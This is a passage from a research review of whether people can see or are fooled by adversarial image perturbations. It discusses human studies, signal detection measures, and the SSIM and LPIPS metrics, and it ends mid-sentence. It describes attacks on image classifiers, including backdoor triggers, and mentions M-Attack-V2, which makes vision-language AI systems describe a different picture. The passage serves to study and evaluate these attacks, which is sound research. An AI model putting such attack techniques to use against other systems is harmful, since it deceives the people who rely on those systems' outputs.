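Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform, for one experiment on handwritten digits and two on CIFAR-10. Each CIFAR-10 experiment had 99 participants in three groups. Every participant labelled 25 images, choosing from the ten classes, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The images appeared at their original size and enlarged two and four times. When enlarged four times, one-pixel stripes have about 5 cycles per degree on the screen and at the distance assumed earlier, and people see stripes of that frequency well.

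The first group saw the original images. The second saw adversarial examples designed to mislead only the network. The third saw images changed by the same amount, but designed to mislead people as well. All the attacks targeted the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

The researchers used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to make the second and third sets differ. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. In the L2 experiment, they first changed each photograph by an L2 distance of exactly 6, choosing a version with high SSIM for the second set and low SSIM for the third. They then took gradient steps to fool the network, rescaling the change to a length of 6 after each step. In the L-infinity experiment, they ran PGD with a limit of 0.1 and adjusted the image after every step to raise SSIM for the second set and lower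 it for the third.

| Budget | Images shown | People | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 of 6 | originals | 25 | 93% | 4.31 |
| L2 of 6 | attack with raised SSIM | 38 | 89% | 4.37 |
| L2 of 6 | built to mislead people too | 36 | 57% | 2.97 |
| L-infinity of 0.1 | originals | 36 | 91% | 4.45 |
| L-infinity of 0.1 | attack with raised SSIM | 31 | 79% | 3.98 |
| L-infinity of 0.1 | built to mislead people too | 32 | 36% | 3.04 |

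The drop from 93% to 89% was not statistically significant, but the groups were small. If individual scores typically varied by about 10 points, these results would be compatible with anything from no drop to a drop of about 9 points. The other three drops were significant.

The 89% accuracy illustrates why accuracy can't be used to measure visibility. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 6 changes each value by about 28 brightness levels on average, roughly twice the strength of Ho-Phuoc's noise. Even if it simply lightened the whole image, a person comparing it with the original would almost certainly notice. But participants were about as confident with these images as with the originals. Sharif and colleagues concluded that 6 is a reasonable bound for L2 attacks, which seems right only if the bound is meant to preserve the label.

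The L2 norm did not predict accuracy well either. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 allows an L2 norm of at most 5.54, yet both attacked groups had lower accuracy under that limit than their counterparts had at an L2 norm of 6. This comparison is rough because the participants were different and the photographs were a new set. The gap between the second and third groups is cleaner evidence, because their images started from the same 100 photographs and had the same L2 limit of 6. Changing the form of the perturbation lowered accuracy by 32 points.

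The confidence ratings help show what kind of mistake people were making. In the digit experiment, a team member edited the third group's images by hand, changing 4.48% of the pixels on average. People labelled only 3% of them correctly, far below the 10% expected from guessing, but their average confidence was still 4.19, so they were reading a different digit and were fairly sure of it. On CIFAR-10, confidence fell to about 3 and accuracy stayed well above 10%, which suggests that many of the photographs had become hard to read without clearly looking like something else.

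These results may not apply to ordinary attacks, because both budgets are large by current standards. An L-infinity limit of 0.1 is 3.2 times the usual 8/255. An L2 norm of 6 is nearly 3.5 times the largest that 8/255 allows, and 18 times the average that Carlini and Wagner needed for a random target on their undefended network. Sharif and colleagues took the 0.1 limit from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, where preprocessing probably made it a smaller change.

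The second group's images also differed from plain PGD images. Raising SSIM probably made them easier to recognise, but attacking an adversarially trained network probably made them harder to recognise, since such attacks tend to produce broader, more object-like changes. It is unclear which effect was larger, so the 79% should not be read as an estimate for PGD in general.

Sharif and colleagues warn that their results do not show that published attacks are visible, and accept that it may be impossible to fool people under lower limits. They claim that a norm limit of this size permits images that people misread, so staying within it does not guarantee that people will still recognize the object.

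### Eight levels and a very robust network

People can also misidentify the object at 8/255, at least when the attack targets a network that is very hard to fool. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network that labelled 93.68% of clean test images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack, about 3 points better than earlier work. They then asked whether people could do better on the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong.

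Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 attacked images, rating their confidence as low or high. They labelled each attacked image just before its clean version, so the clean version could not reveal the answer. But this test was less independent than one with separate groups of strangers. The raters knew they were looking at attacks, and the web page showed them their running scores, so they could have learned what the perturbations did.

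The raters' accuracy averaged 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones, and each rater's fell by at least 21%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at 90.46%, assuming that people would have labelled the other 7,371 images perfectly. That implies the raters were right on about 64% of the images they saw. GPT-4, which did the same task as a fourth rater, was right on 44%.

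Assuming a perfect score on the other images is generous, because people make mistakes even on clean CIFAR-10 photographs. If they mislabelled 4% of those 7,371 images, the overall figure would fall to about 87.5%.

The network mislabelled 632 test images before any attack. These also count as failures under AutoAttack and would make up about a quarter of the 2,629. AutoAttack's standard software leaves such images unaltered. If that happened here, the drop on the images that were attacked must have been about a third larger than the average drop.

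### Images that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues argue that many of these apparent errors were correct answers. If an attack makes a horse look like a dog, a person or network that answers "dog" is correct. They call such images invalid. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one human did so with high confidence. 1,902 images were valid and 727, about 7% of the full test set, were invalid.

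Invalid images are not, strictly speaking, adversarial examples. Of these images, 39% were described as deceptive, meaning that the network and most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer. In the rest, no object was clear. The perturbations in the deceptive images seemed to add features of birds, deer or dogs.

The number 727 probably overstates the attack's effect. Under the rule, an image counts even if the raters mislabelled its clean version, and they seem to have mislabelled between 11% and 15% of the clean images, depending on how one reads the 25% drop. So some of the 727 photographs may have been ambiguous before the attack, like the 29 test images for which none of Ho-Phuoc's students chose the official label.

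Removing the invalid images raises the network's score under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 79.49%. It also raises the estimated human score to 96.46%, though this increase is partly circular because the same human answers were used to choose which images to remove.

Bartoldson and colleagues found some support for a ceiling near 90% in a separate calculation. They trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of computer-generated images, and fitted the loss under attack to a formula. For training images of perfect quality, it is

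$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

*N* is the number of parameters in the network and *D* is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as *N* and *D* grow, leaving a loss of *E* that no amount of training removes. The fit gave *E* = 0.48. Accuracy under attack was approximately 1.2575 − 0.7496*L*, where *L* is the loss. Setting *L* to 0.48 gives a ceiling of 89.8%, near the human estimate of 90.46%.

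The match is less precise than it looks. Another formula fitted to the same kind of data gave *E* = 0.52, which lowers the ceiling to 86.8%. These accuracies also come from a 40-step PGD attack, and networks typically score about 1 point higher against that than against AutoAttack. The raters' answers directly support the idea that some attacked images have lost their labels, so that idea does not depend on the match.

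The study used only images that fooled an exceptionally robust network, so it does not show that 8/255 is enough to fool people in general. Bartoldson and colleagues cite 2023 ImageNet research that found attacks fool people more easily when the target network has been made robust first. Much smaller changes fool an ordinary network, and an attacker who stops there has no reason to make a horse look like a dog. Bartoldson and colleagues also note that the attacks were designed against the network, so the human scores do not measure how people would do against attacks aimed directly at human vision.

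The same problem may affect training. In one example, the ten-step PGD attack used to train the network changed an image of a horse so that it looked just as much like a dog. Training the network to label this image a horse may teach it something false.

### When the network is right and people are lost

A change can also be large and obvious to people but leave the network's answer untouched. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reverses the usual conditions, so that the perturbation has a minimum size and the label must stay correct:

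$$\|x'-x\|_2\geq\varepsilon_l,\qquad f(x')=y$$

The attack repeatedly changes the image to lower the loss for the correct label. Whenever the change is shorter than a set minimum, the attack scales it up to that length. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the pictures turned into coloured noise as the minimum grew, but the network still predicted the correct label with a probability of almost 1.

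Borji collected human data only in a pilot with five people and 260 judgements. Participants saw one image at a time and chose a class or "cannot tell". As a control, some images had random Gaussian noise with the same L2 norm as the attack. The paper's main "human" curve comes from a second network, VGG-11, used as a substitute for people.

| L2 norm of the change | People, attack | VGG-11, attack | People, noise | VGG-11, noise |
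|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 93% | 85% | 93% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 97% | 81% | 54% |
| 5 | 63% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 8 | 37% | 64% | 44% | 15% |
| 16 | 8% | 49% | 5% | 15% |

With so few judgements, the individual percentages are very uncertain. The 63% comes from 19 answers and has a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 84%, and the 8% is one correct answer out of 12. The overall fall is still too steep to be due to chance. At a norm of 16, most of the wrong answers were "cannot tell", which people chose for 83% of the attacked images. Participants in Sharif and colleagues' experiments had to choose one of the ten classes, so the lowest scores are hard to compare between the two studies.

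VGG-11 was a poor substitute for people. It recognised about half of the most heavily attacked images, while people recognised hardly any, and it did much worse than people on images with moderate noise. Borji uses the wide gap between VGG-11's scores on attacked and noisy images to argue that the structure of the perturbation matters, not just its size. That may be true of networks, but people's scores on the two kinds of image were too close to tell apart with this sample.

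The five people scored 81% on noise with a norm of 2.5, which is reasonably consistent with the 90% that Ho-Phuoc's single participant scored at about 2.8, though neither measurement is precise.

### Agreeing with a label instead of choosing one

The wording of the question can affect people's answers as much as the perturbation does. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) attacked 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photographs from 20 classes with up to ten small FGSM steps, which cut a ResNet-101's accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%. They then showed each attacked image to five online workers with the network's wrong label, and asked whether that label was relevant to the image rather than asking them to name the object.

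The workers accepted 22.01% of the wrong labels. Judging by the paper's error rates, this appears to be the share that at least four of the five workers accepted. Each step of the attack was only 0.001, so if the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, no value could move by more than about 2.5 levels. Changes that small make it less likely that the attack changed what people saw in more than a fifth of the photographs, which is one possible reading of the result.

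The better explanation is that many of the wrong labels described something else in the picture. When Stock and Cisse asked workers the same question about the network's mistakes on unaltered photographs, about 58% of those mistakes met the same standard. ImageNet gives each picture one official label, even if the picture shows several things. A picture labelled "airliner" also shows a wing, so a worker asked whether "wing" is relevant will say yes. An untargeted attack can succeed by pushing the network towards another object in the picture. In one example, the attack changed a jeep's label to "ambulance", and a red cross in the picture supported the new label.

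The workers accepted even more of the wrong labels, 30.80%, when they saw only the segments of the image that had contributed most to the network's answer. The perturbation was the same, but an unlikely label could look plausible without the rest of the image.

CIFAR-10 should be less prone to this, because its ten classes do not overlap and most of its photographs show one main object. Still, a worker shown a blurry deer and asked "Is this a horse?" may well say yes, even though the same worker would have answered "deer" if left to choose. A study that reports how often people "agreed with the network" needs to list the answers they could choose from.

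### Small biases in forced choices

An experiment that lets people choose between only a few answers can detect influences too weak to change what they would call the object, but people may guess from superficial clues. Zhou and Firestone argued in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people can often work out a network's wrong answers. Their images included digits with up to 14% of the pixels changed and photographs with a conspicuous patch near the border. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that much of this agreement came from educated guesses based on features such as colour. When they controlled the choice of images and answers, agreement with the networks fell to near chance.

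Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, used perturbations that covered the whole photograph. They computed them on ten ImageNet networks at once, after adding a first layer that blurred the picture towards its edges, much as the eye does. They set the budget at 32 levels so that the perturbation would be noticeable but too small to change the class for someone with unlimited time. Each of the 38 participants saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns to stop further processing, and then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

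Errors might rise under these conditions only because noise makes a briefly shown picture harder to recognize. To check this, the researchers also showed photographs with the same perturbation turned upside down, which keeps the strength and general texture of the noise but stops its details from lining up with the picture.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report what appears to be the same experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. Error rates were between 4 and 9 percentage points higher with the real perturbation than with the inverted one. They acknowledge that part of the difference may come from the perturbation covering important details, such as a cat's ears. When 50 other people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, their error rate was still 13.5% with the real perturbation and 8.9% with the inverted one.

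Veerabadran and colleagues ran three further experiments with no time limit and smaller budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. In each, almost 400 people saw two versions of one photograph side by side, at 256 by 256 pixels, and chose the one that looked more like a given class.

In the most demanding version, neither the photograph nor the question gave participants a sensible reason to choose one image over the other. A participant might see two pictures of an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards a different class, and have to say which looked more like a cat. In other trials the question named the other class, so people could not do well by always picking the noisier or sharper image.

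People chose the image that the attack favoured more often than chance in all three experiments, and the bias grew with the perturbation budget. In the version with two different target classes, with changes of only 2 levels, people chose that image in 52% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This small effect is statistically reliable because so many people took part. A neural network that had not been used to build the attack chose the favoured image in 85.3% of trials.

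The type of network also mattered. When people chose between perturbations from a transformer and from a convolutional network, with a budget of 16 levels, they picked the transformer's version as closer to the target class about 61% of the time. The transformer's perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people's preferences correlated weakly with the strength of these edges. As in the results on robust networks, changes with more visible structure had more effect on people.

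Veerabadran and colleagues also asked people to name single perturbed images. Participants made relatively few errors even at 16 levels, twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget, so the earlier results do not mean that they saw a cat in the omelette. However, the 52% is difficult to reconcile with strict indistinguishability. People who could extract no information from a change of 2 levels would be expected to choose the favoured image only half the time, whether or not they felt that they were guessing.

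## Do people notice that an image was altered

People can often name the object in a visibly altered picture, so researchers testing detection ask about the change itself, with questions such as "Are these two images identical?" or "Does this image look altered?"

Whether people notice an alteration depends heavily on what they can compare the image with. In a side-by-side test, participants can look back and forth between the original and the altered image. This is the natural way to find out whether two images are indistinguishable, and Göpfert and colleagues used it to test BIM. In a test from memory, participants see the original first and the other image later, when they may have forgotten details such as how grainy the sky was. In a single-image test, they never see the original and can only judge whether the picture looks normal, so the test measures whether the change is inconspicuous.

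### Hits, false alarms and d′

A detection experiment also needs unaltered images, because some people are more suspicious than others. Someone who answers "altered" every time will label every altered image correctly, even without noticing any of the changes. Researchers therefore need both the hit rate, which is the share of altered images that participants call altered, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of unaltered images that they call altered.

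Signal detection theory combines the two rates into one measure of sensitivity. It assumes that every image gives the observer some impression of tampering, which varies from image to image but is stronger on average for altered ones. The observer answers "altered" whenever the impression exceeds a personal cutoff. If the impressions from altered and unaltered images follow two bell curves of equal width, the sensitivity index d′ is the distance between their centres, in standard deviations:

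$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

*H* is the hit rate, *F* is the false-alarm rate, and *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A share of 50% has a *z* of 0, 60% has 0.25 and 90% has 1.28. Shares below 50% have negative values, so 40% has −0.25.

Suppose one group flags 60% of the altered images and 40% of the clean ones. Its d′ is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A second group also flags 60% of the altered images but only 10% of the clean ones, so its d′ is 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5. The second group is much better at telling altered images from clean ones, even though both groups have the same hit rate. A d′ of 0 means that people cannot tell altered images from clean ones.

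People can change their cutoff without seeing the images any differently. If the second group became more suspicious and flagged 40% of the clean images, the model predicts that it would flag 90% of the altered ones, and d′ would still be 1.5. Detection rates of 60% and 90% can therefore reflect the same ability to tell altered images from clean ones.

Studies of adversarial images rarely report d′, but readers can calculate it from the hit and false-alarm rates. The result is approximate because averaging over people with different cutoffs usually lowers it a little, and side-by-side comparisons strictly need a more complicated model.

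### Detection at different budgets

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, tested how often people notice changes of up to 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels. They recruited 330 people through Prolific, and each person judged 50 bird photographs from the CUB-200-2011 dataset, resized to 224 by 224 pixels. Redgrave and Czajka also trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 but used none of its images in the human test.

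The instructions showed participants two pairs of photographs, each with one clean and one altered. The alteration was 8/255 in the first pair and 1/255 in the second, which warned participants that the change could be hard to see.

People flagged over 80% of the images altered at 8/255 and more than half at 4/255, but almost always missed the smallest changes. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that attacks at 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as truly successful.

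The 80% has to be judged against the false-alarm rate, which Redgrave and Czajka plot but do not discuss. If people also flagged 10% of the clean photographs, d′ would be 2.1, but if they flagged 40%, it would be only 1.1. The lower rate seems more likely, because people rarely flagged photographs with one-level changes and are unlikely to have flagged clean ones more often.

The design probably made detection easier in two ways. Each person saw five versions of all ten photographs, so someone who remembered the clean version of a heron could compare the others with it. Also, 40 of the 50 images were altered, so anyone who sensed this had good reason to answer "perturbed" more often.

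*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much lower hit rate at 8/255. Its attack, M-Attack-V2, is meant to make AI systems that answer questions about pictures describe a different picture. Participants labelled 50 photographs, half of them altered, as "perturbed" or "clean". The photographs came from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, which supplied them at 299 by 299 pixels. The results are averages over ten groups of participants.

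| Budget | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.9 |
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 1.9 |

At 16/255, participants were 21 times as likely to flag an altered image as a clean one. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that participants still missed 58% of the altered images even though they were looking for them. They missed so many because they had a very cautious cutoff for flagging an image. With the same sensitivity and a neutral cutoff, the model predicts that they would have been right about 82% of the time at 16/255 and 67% at 8/255, compared with 50% for guessing.

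A difference in cutoff probably does not explain the whole gap between 27% here and over 80% for the birds. With a d′ of 0.9, Zhao and colleagues' participants would have had to flag about 48% of the clean images to correctly flag 80% of the altered ones. Redgrave and Czajka's participants probably flagged far fewer clean images, so the changes to the bird photographs do seem to have been easier to see. The attacks differed, and the strong example at the start, the repeated birds, and the smooth sky or water behind many birds may also have helped.

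### One budget, four attacks

Zhao and colleagues ran a second test to compare attacks at the same budget of 16/255. They showed ten people 40 images each, ten from each of four attacks. They told participants that exactly half of the images were altered and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most altered.

All 40 images were altered. The results confirm this, because the average participant picked 8.4, 5.4, 3.2 and 3.0 images from the four attacks, which accounts for all 20 picks and leaves none for clean images.

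| Attack | Images picked | Root-mean-square change, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 14.5 |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 15.3 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 11.2 |
| M-Attack | 30% | 9.2 |

The percentages rank the attacks but are not detection rates. They must average 50% however visible the attacks are, so M-Attack might still have scored 30% even if all four had been obvious. Since there were no clean images, there is also no false-alarm rate to compare the picks with.

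People picked AnyAttack's images much more often than SSA-CWA's, although AnyAttack's average change was slightly smaller. The form of the perturbation therefore seems to have mattered as well as its size.

Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, found an even wider spread with black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only the network's outputs. They surveyed 127 people about cat photographs from Animals-10, a collection of web images that are much larger than CIFAR-10 images. Each attack tried to make a classifier label a cat as a dog, with a budget of 0.05, or almost 13 levels. Participants rated each picture from 0 (not altered) to 3 (very much visible).

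| Attack | How it changes the image | Rated 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT | adds mostly broad wave patterns | 82.34% |
| ECLIPSE | follows a blurred estimate of the gradient | 62.55% |
| SimBA | changes separate pixel values | 27.23% |
| Square Attack | adds coloured squares | 8.94% |

A score of 1 means "slightly visible", so the last column includes some images in which people did notice a change. The scores for SimBA-DCT were very similar to those for unaltered photographs, while more than half of the answers for SimBA and Square Attack were "very much visible". Visibility varied this much even though all four attacks had the same limit on the largest change.

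SimBA-DCT's result fits the idea that broad changes can blend into a photograph, but smoothing does not always hide an attack. When Panebianco and colleagues also asked people to compare ECLIPSE images with versions made without the blur, over half found the alteration more visible in the blurred version.

### Knowledge and suspicion

Before showing the images, Panebianco and colleagues asked participants whether they knew what an adversarial example was. Those who did not know gave higher scores to every kind of image, including the unaltered ones. Both groups ranked the attacks in the same order.

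This suggests that the groups had different cutoffs for calling an image altered, not necessarily different abilities to see the changes. If researchers had counted only the altered images that each group flagged, the people who knew less would have seemed better at detecting changes.

Participants who knew the term more often had a scientific or technical background, and the two groups may have differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that this knowledge made people less suspicious. The researchers recruited through a student mailing list and social media, and believe that most participants were under 30.

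How often people suspect a clean image can also depend on the other images in the test. In Zhao and colleagues' first test, people wrongly flagged 6.9% of the clean images when the attacks were faint, but only 2% when they were stronger. The more obvious examples may have given people a clearer idea of what to look for, and so less reason to doubt the clean images.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

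A small experiment can easily miss a real difference between altered and clean images, yet researchers sometimes conclude that an attack is invisible because their experiment found no significant difference.

Suppose one person judges 25 altered and 25 clean images, and flags 8 of the altered ones and 5 of the clean ones. The rates are 32% and 20%, and the difference is not statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −12 to +36 points, so the person may be quite good at spotting the attack. If 40 people each judged the same number of images and produced the same overall rates, the difference would be very hard to attribute to chance. Smaller experiments are more likely to miss a real difference, so a researcher who relied on significance alone could mistake a small sample for evidence that the perturbation is invisible.

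*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) uses equivalence testing to evaluate attacks with human participants. The researcher first decides how large a difference would be negligible, then has to show that the actual difference is smaller. Participants rate images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and a difference of up to 0.2 points between the average ratings of real and altered images counts as negligible.

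The procedure runs two one-sided tests. Writing *μ* for the average rating, the two hypotheses that the data must rule out are

$$\mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{altered}}<-0.2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{altered}}>0.2$$

The two kinds of image count as practically equivalent if both tests are significant. At the usual 5% level, this happens when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. An interval from −0.05 to 0.15 passes, and so does one from 0.08 to 0.16, where the ratings clearly differ but by little enough to ignore. An interval from −0.3 to 0.4 fails, although it includes zero, because the experiment was too imprecise to rule out a noticeable difference.

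Anyone who claims that the perturbations are invisible now has to show it, and a larger experiment makes a true claim easier to support. But the conclusion depends on the margin, which Fazlija and colleagues based on how much the average rating of real images varied in simulated samples of 50 participants. That is a reasonable choice for this rating scale, but another experiment would need its own margin.

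The test compares only average ratings, so an attack could pass it even if people could sometimes tell altered images from real ones. If an attack made half of the images look more natural and the other half less natural, the average rating might not change. The participants also never see an altered image next to its original, so SCOOTER tests whether changes are inconspicuous.

### Six attacks that people noticed

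Fazlija and colleagues applied SCOOTER to six unrestricted attacks, which do not limit the norm of the change. Three change the colours of a photograph, and three use diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise. The photographs came from ImageNet, and the attacks targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

Altogether, 346 people completed the study, 50 to 74 for each attack. They had to pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the modified image in at least five of six practice pairs. Each person then rated 50 real photographs, 50 altered ones and six images used to check whether they were paying attention.

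| Attack | What it tends to change | Altered images | Real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | sharper edges, distorted backgrounds | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | the whole picture, redrawn | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | hue and saturation everywhere | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | background edges and textures | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | distinct patches of colour | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
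| NCF | strong colours across the picture | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

AdvPP had the smallest gap of all the attacks, and it was still more than five times the 0.2 margin that SCOOTER allows.

Fazlija and colleagues rightly conclude that the attacks were noticeable, but strictly, the failed equivalence tests they describe as significant evidence don't show this. A test may fail simply because the experiment was too small, and equivalence testing is supposed to prevent people from treating a failed test as evidence of the opposite. Their conclusion is supported by the p-value for the upper limit, which was 1.000 for every attack. This can happen only if the measured gap lies far above 0.2, so a test in the opposite direction would have been highly significant.

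The figures may exaggerate how visible the attacks would be to the general public. Of the 599 people invited, 117 failed the practice pairs, so the final group had already shown it could recognise modified images. Attacks on the robust network may also have needed larger changes than attacks on an ordinary one.

AdvPP and ACA also lowered the average ratings of the real photographs to 0.59 and 0.72, compared with 0.92 to 1.03 in the other experiments. Participants took about 23 minutes on average, instead of 18 or 19. If the altered images are hard to recognise, people may start to doubt the real ones. Researchers therefore cannot reuse an average rating for real photographs from an earlier experiment with different attacks.

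All six attacks make large, structured changes, so SCOOTER's results do not directly apply to the faint noise of FGSM, BIM or Carlini-Wagner. The results show how unreliable an attack designer's own impression can be, because the papers that introduced such attacks claimed people would not notice the changes.

### FGSM, BIM and Carlini-Wagner in one study

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, come closest to a detection test of the three attacks on CIFAR-10. They applied 20 attacks, including FGSM, BIM and the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner, to CIFAR-10, ImageNet and four datasets of traffic signs or digits. Attacks that needed a perturbation budget used 8/255.

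Ten of the 20 attacks were backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with a network during training so that it responds to a particular signal, such as a small black-and-white square. Some of these signals are easy to see, so averages over all 20 overstate the visibility of ordinary adversarial noise.

Computer science students at three institutions completed 1,526 questionnaires with 20 items each. In one version they compared each image with its original, in another they saw three clean images from the same dataset for reference, and in the third they saw only the image.

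| What participants could compare | Altered images flagged | Unaltered images flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image and its original | 75.9% | 5.2% | 2.3 |
| The image and three clean examples | 62.2% | 12.5% | 1.5 |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.7% | 1.2 |

Without the clean examples, participants were more suspicious. They caught more attacks, but their false alarms nearly doubled, and d′, which measures how well they told altered images from normal ones, fell from 1.5 to 1.2. Liu and colleagues took the increase in caught attacks as evidence against the idea that people miss attacks more easily when they don't know the dataset, but the drop in d′ means the idea may well be correct.

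Access to the original mattered most for changes that look natural on their own. For example, one backdoor attack applies an Instagram filter to the whole image. People noticed the filter 98.6% of the time when they saw the filtered image next to the original, but only 33% to 39% of the time in the other two versions of the test.

The results for adversarial noise were less extreme. For the nine attacks that add noise to the whole image without modifying the network, the average hit rate was 62.0% when altered images were shown next to the original and 49.4% when they were shown with clean examples. Combined with the overall false-alarm rates, these hit rates give d′ values of about 1.9 and 1.1.

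Carlini-Wagner was one of the two hardest attacks to spot. When people saw the altered image next to the original, they noticed the change either 23.3% or 28.5% of the time. The figure is uncertain because the paper seems to give 23.3% for Carlini-Wagner and 28.5% for WaNet, a backdoor attack that slightly warps the image, but then describes WaNet as the hardest to spot in this test. Either figure is well above the false-alarm rate of 5.2%, with a d′ of about 0.9 or 1.1. People judged most of the Carlini-Wagner images identical to their originals, but they noticed enough of the changes to show that the attack was not completely invisible.

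If every attack counts equally, the other eight noise attacks must have had an average hit rate of about 67%. They included FGSM and BIM, whose perturbations were much larger than Carlini-Wagner's. The mean PSNR over all six datasets was 30.4 dB for FGSM, 32.8 dB for BIM and 44.3 dB for Carlini-Wagner. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 and a Carlini-Wagner attack with a random target should give similar values, so the test used perturbations of realistic size.

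However, the hit rates are averages over six datasets with very different pictures. Liu and colleagues found that noise was harder to notice on ImageNet's complex photographs, while most attacks were easy to notice on synthetic digits with plain backgrounds, which is consistent with masking. The averages may therefore be poor estimates for CIFAR-10.

False alarms also varied between datasets. Small, blurry images can look altered even when they aren't. The false alarm rate stayed below 5.5% for ImageNet in every version, but for MNIST-M, which places handwritten digits on patches of photographs, it reached 30.3% with clean examples and 48.8% without. If all the datasets contributed equally, the remaining four, including CIFAR-10, averaged about 10% or 11% with examples and 22% or 23% without.

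The screen may also have affected the results. Liu and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to four times their original size. On a screen with pixels half as wide, the images would also be half as wide and fine noise would be harder to see, unless the browser scaled them up. Fazlija and colleagues excluded phones and tablets from SCOOTER, but the resolution of their participants' screens still varied.

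How much time and attention people give the images also matters. Half of the side-by-side questionnaires took 91 seconds or less, which is under five seconds per pair. Liu and colleagues had first paid for 200 questionnaires on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Workers there called about half of the pairs different, whether the two images were identical or showed completely different things. Without those obvious check pairs, the answers might have looked like evidence that people could not see the attacks.

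No published study seems to give both hit and false-alarm rates for FGSM, BIM and Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10 alone. Liu and colleagues chart the CIFAR-10 hit rates of individual attacks for the version of their study with clean examples, but each rate probably comes from few answers. That version collected 10,209 answers for 23 attack settings on six datasets, an average of at most about 74 for each combination of setting and dataset. With 74 answers, a hit rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ±11 percentage points.

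## Which similarity measures agree with people

Testing people takes time and money, so most papers on attacks rely on a calculated distance instead. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used a pixel norm. Of those 27, half used one because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception.

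A distance measure can be large for two images that look alike, and a defender who relies on it will then overlook attacks that people would not see either. It can also be small for two images that look different, so an attack that counts as invisible may be obvious to people.

### How SSIM works

SSIM is mainly a tool for judging how much compression has damaged a picture. It compares two images one small window at a time and averages the scores. Suppose *x* and *y* are matching windows with average values *μ*, standard deviations *σ* and covariance *σ*ₓᵧ. The score for that window is

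$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{xy}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_3}$$

The three factors compare brightness, contrast and structure. The constants keep the fractions stable when a window is very dark or very flat. With the usual settings for pixel values from 0 to 255, *C*₁ is about 6.5, *C*₂ is about 58.5 and *C*₃ is half of *C*₂.

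The earlier example of sky and fur shows what this adds to a norm. The sky varied by 2 levels and the fur by 30. If their average values are 190 and 120, the formula gives roughly these scores:

| Change | SSIM on sky | SSIM on fur | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise of 8 levels | 0.51 | 0.97 | 30.1 dB |
| Every value raised by 8 levels | 0.999 | 0.998 | 30.1 dB |

PSNR is the same in every case, but SSIM is much lower for noise on the sky, where people would notice it more easily. SSIM therefore captures some of the effect of masking. It also barely changes when the whole picture gets brighter, although a viewer comparing the picture with the original might notice.

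### How LPIPS works

Richard Zhang, Phillip Isola and three colleagues introduced LPIPS in 2018, after finding that the activations inside an image classifier predict fairly well how similar two pictures look to people. In a convolutional network, each layer's activations form a grid with a list of numbers at each position. In an early layer, one number might be high at a vertical edge and another at a patch of orange.

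To compare two images, the software runs both through the same network and divides each list by its Euclidean length. It then measures how far apart the matching lists are. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use this version:

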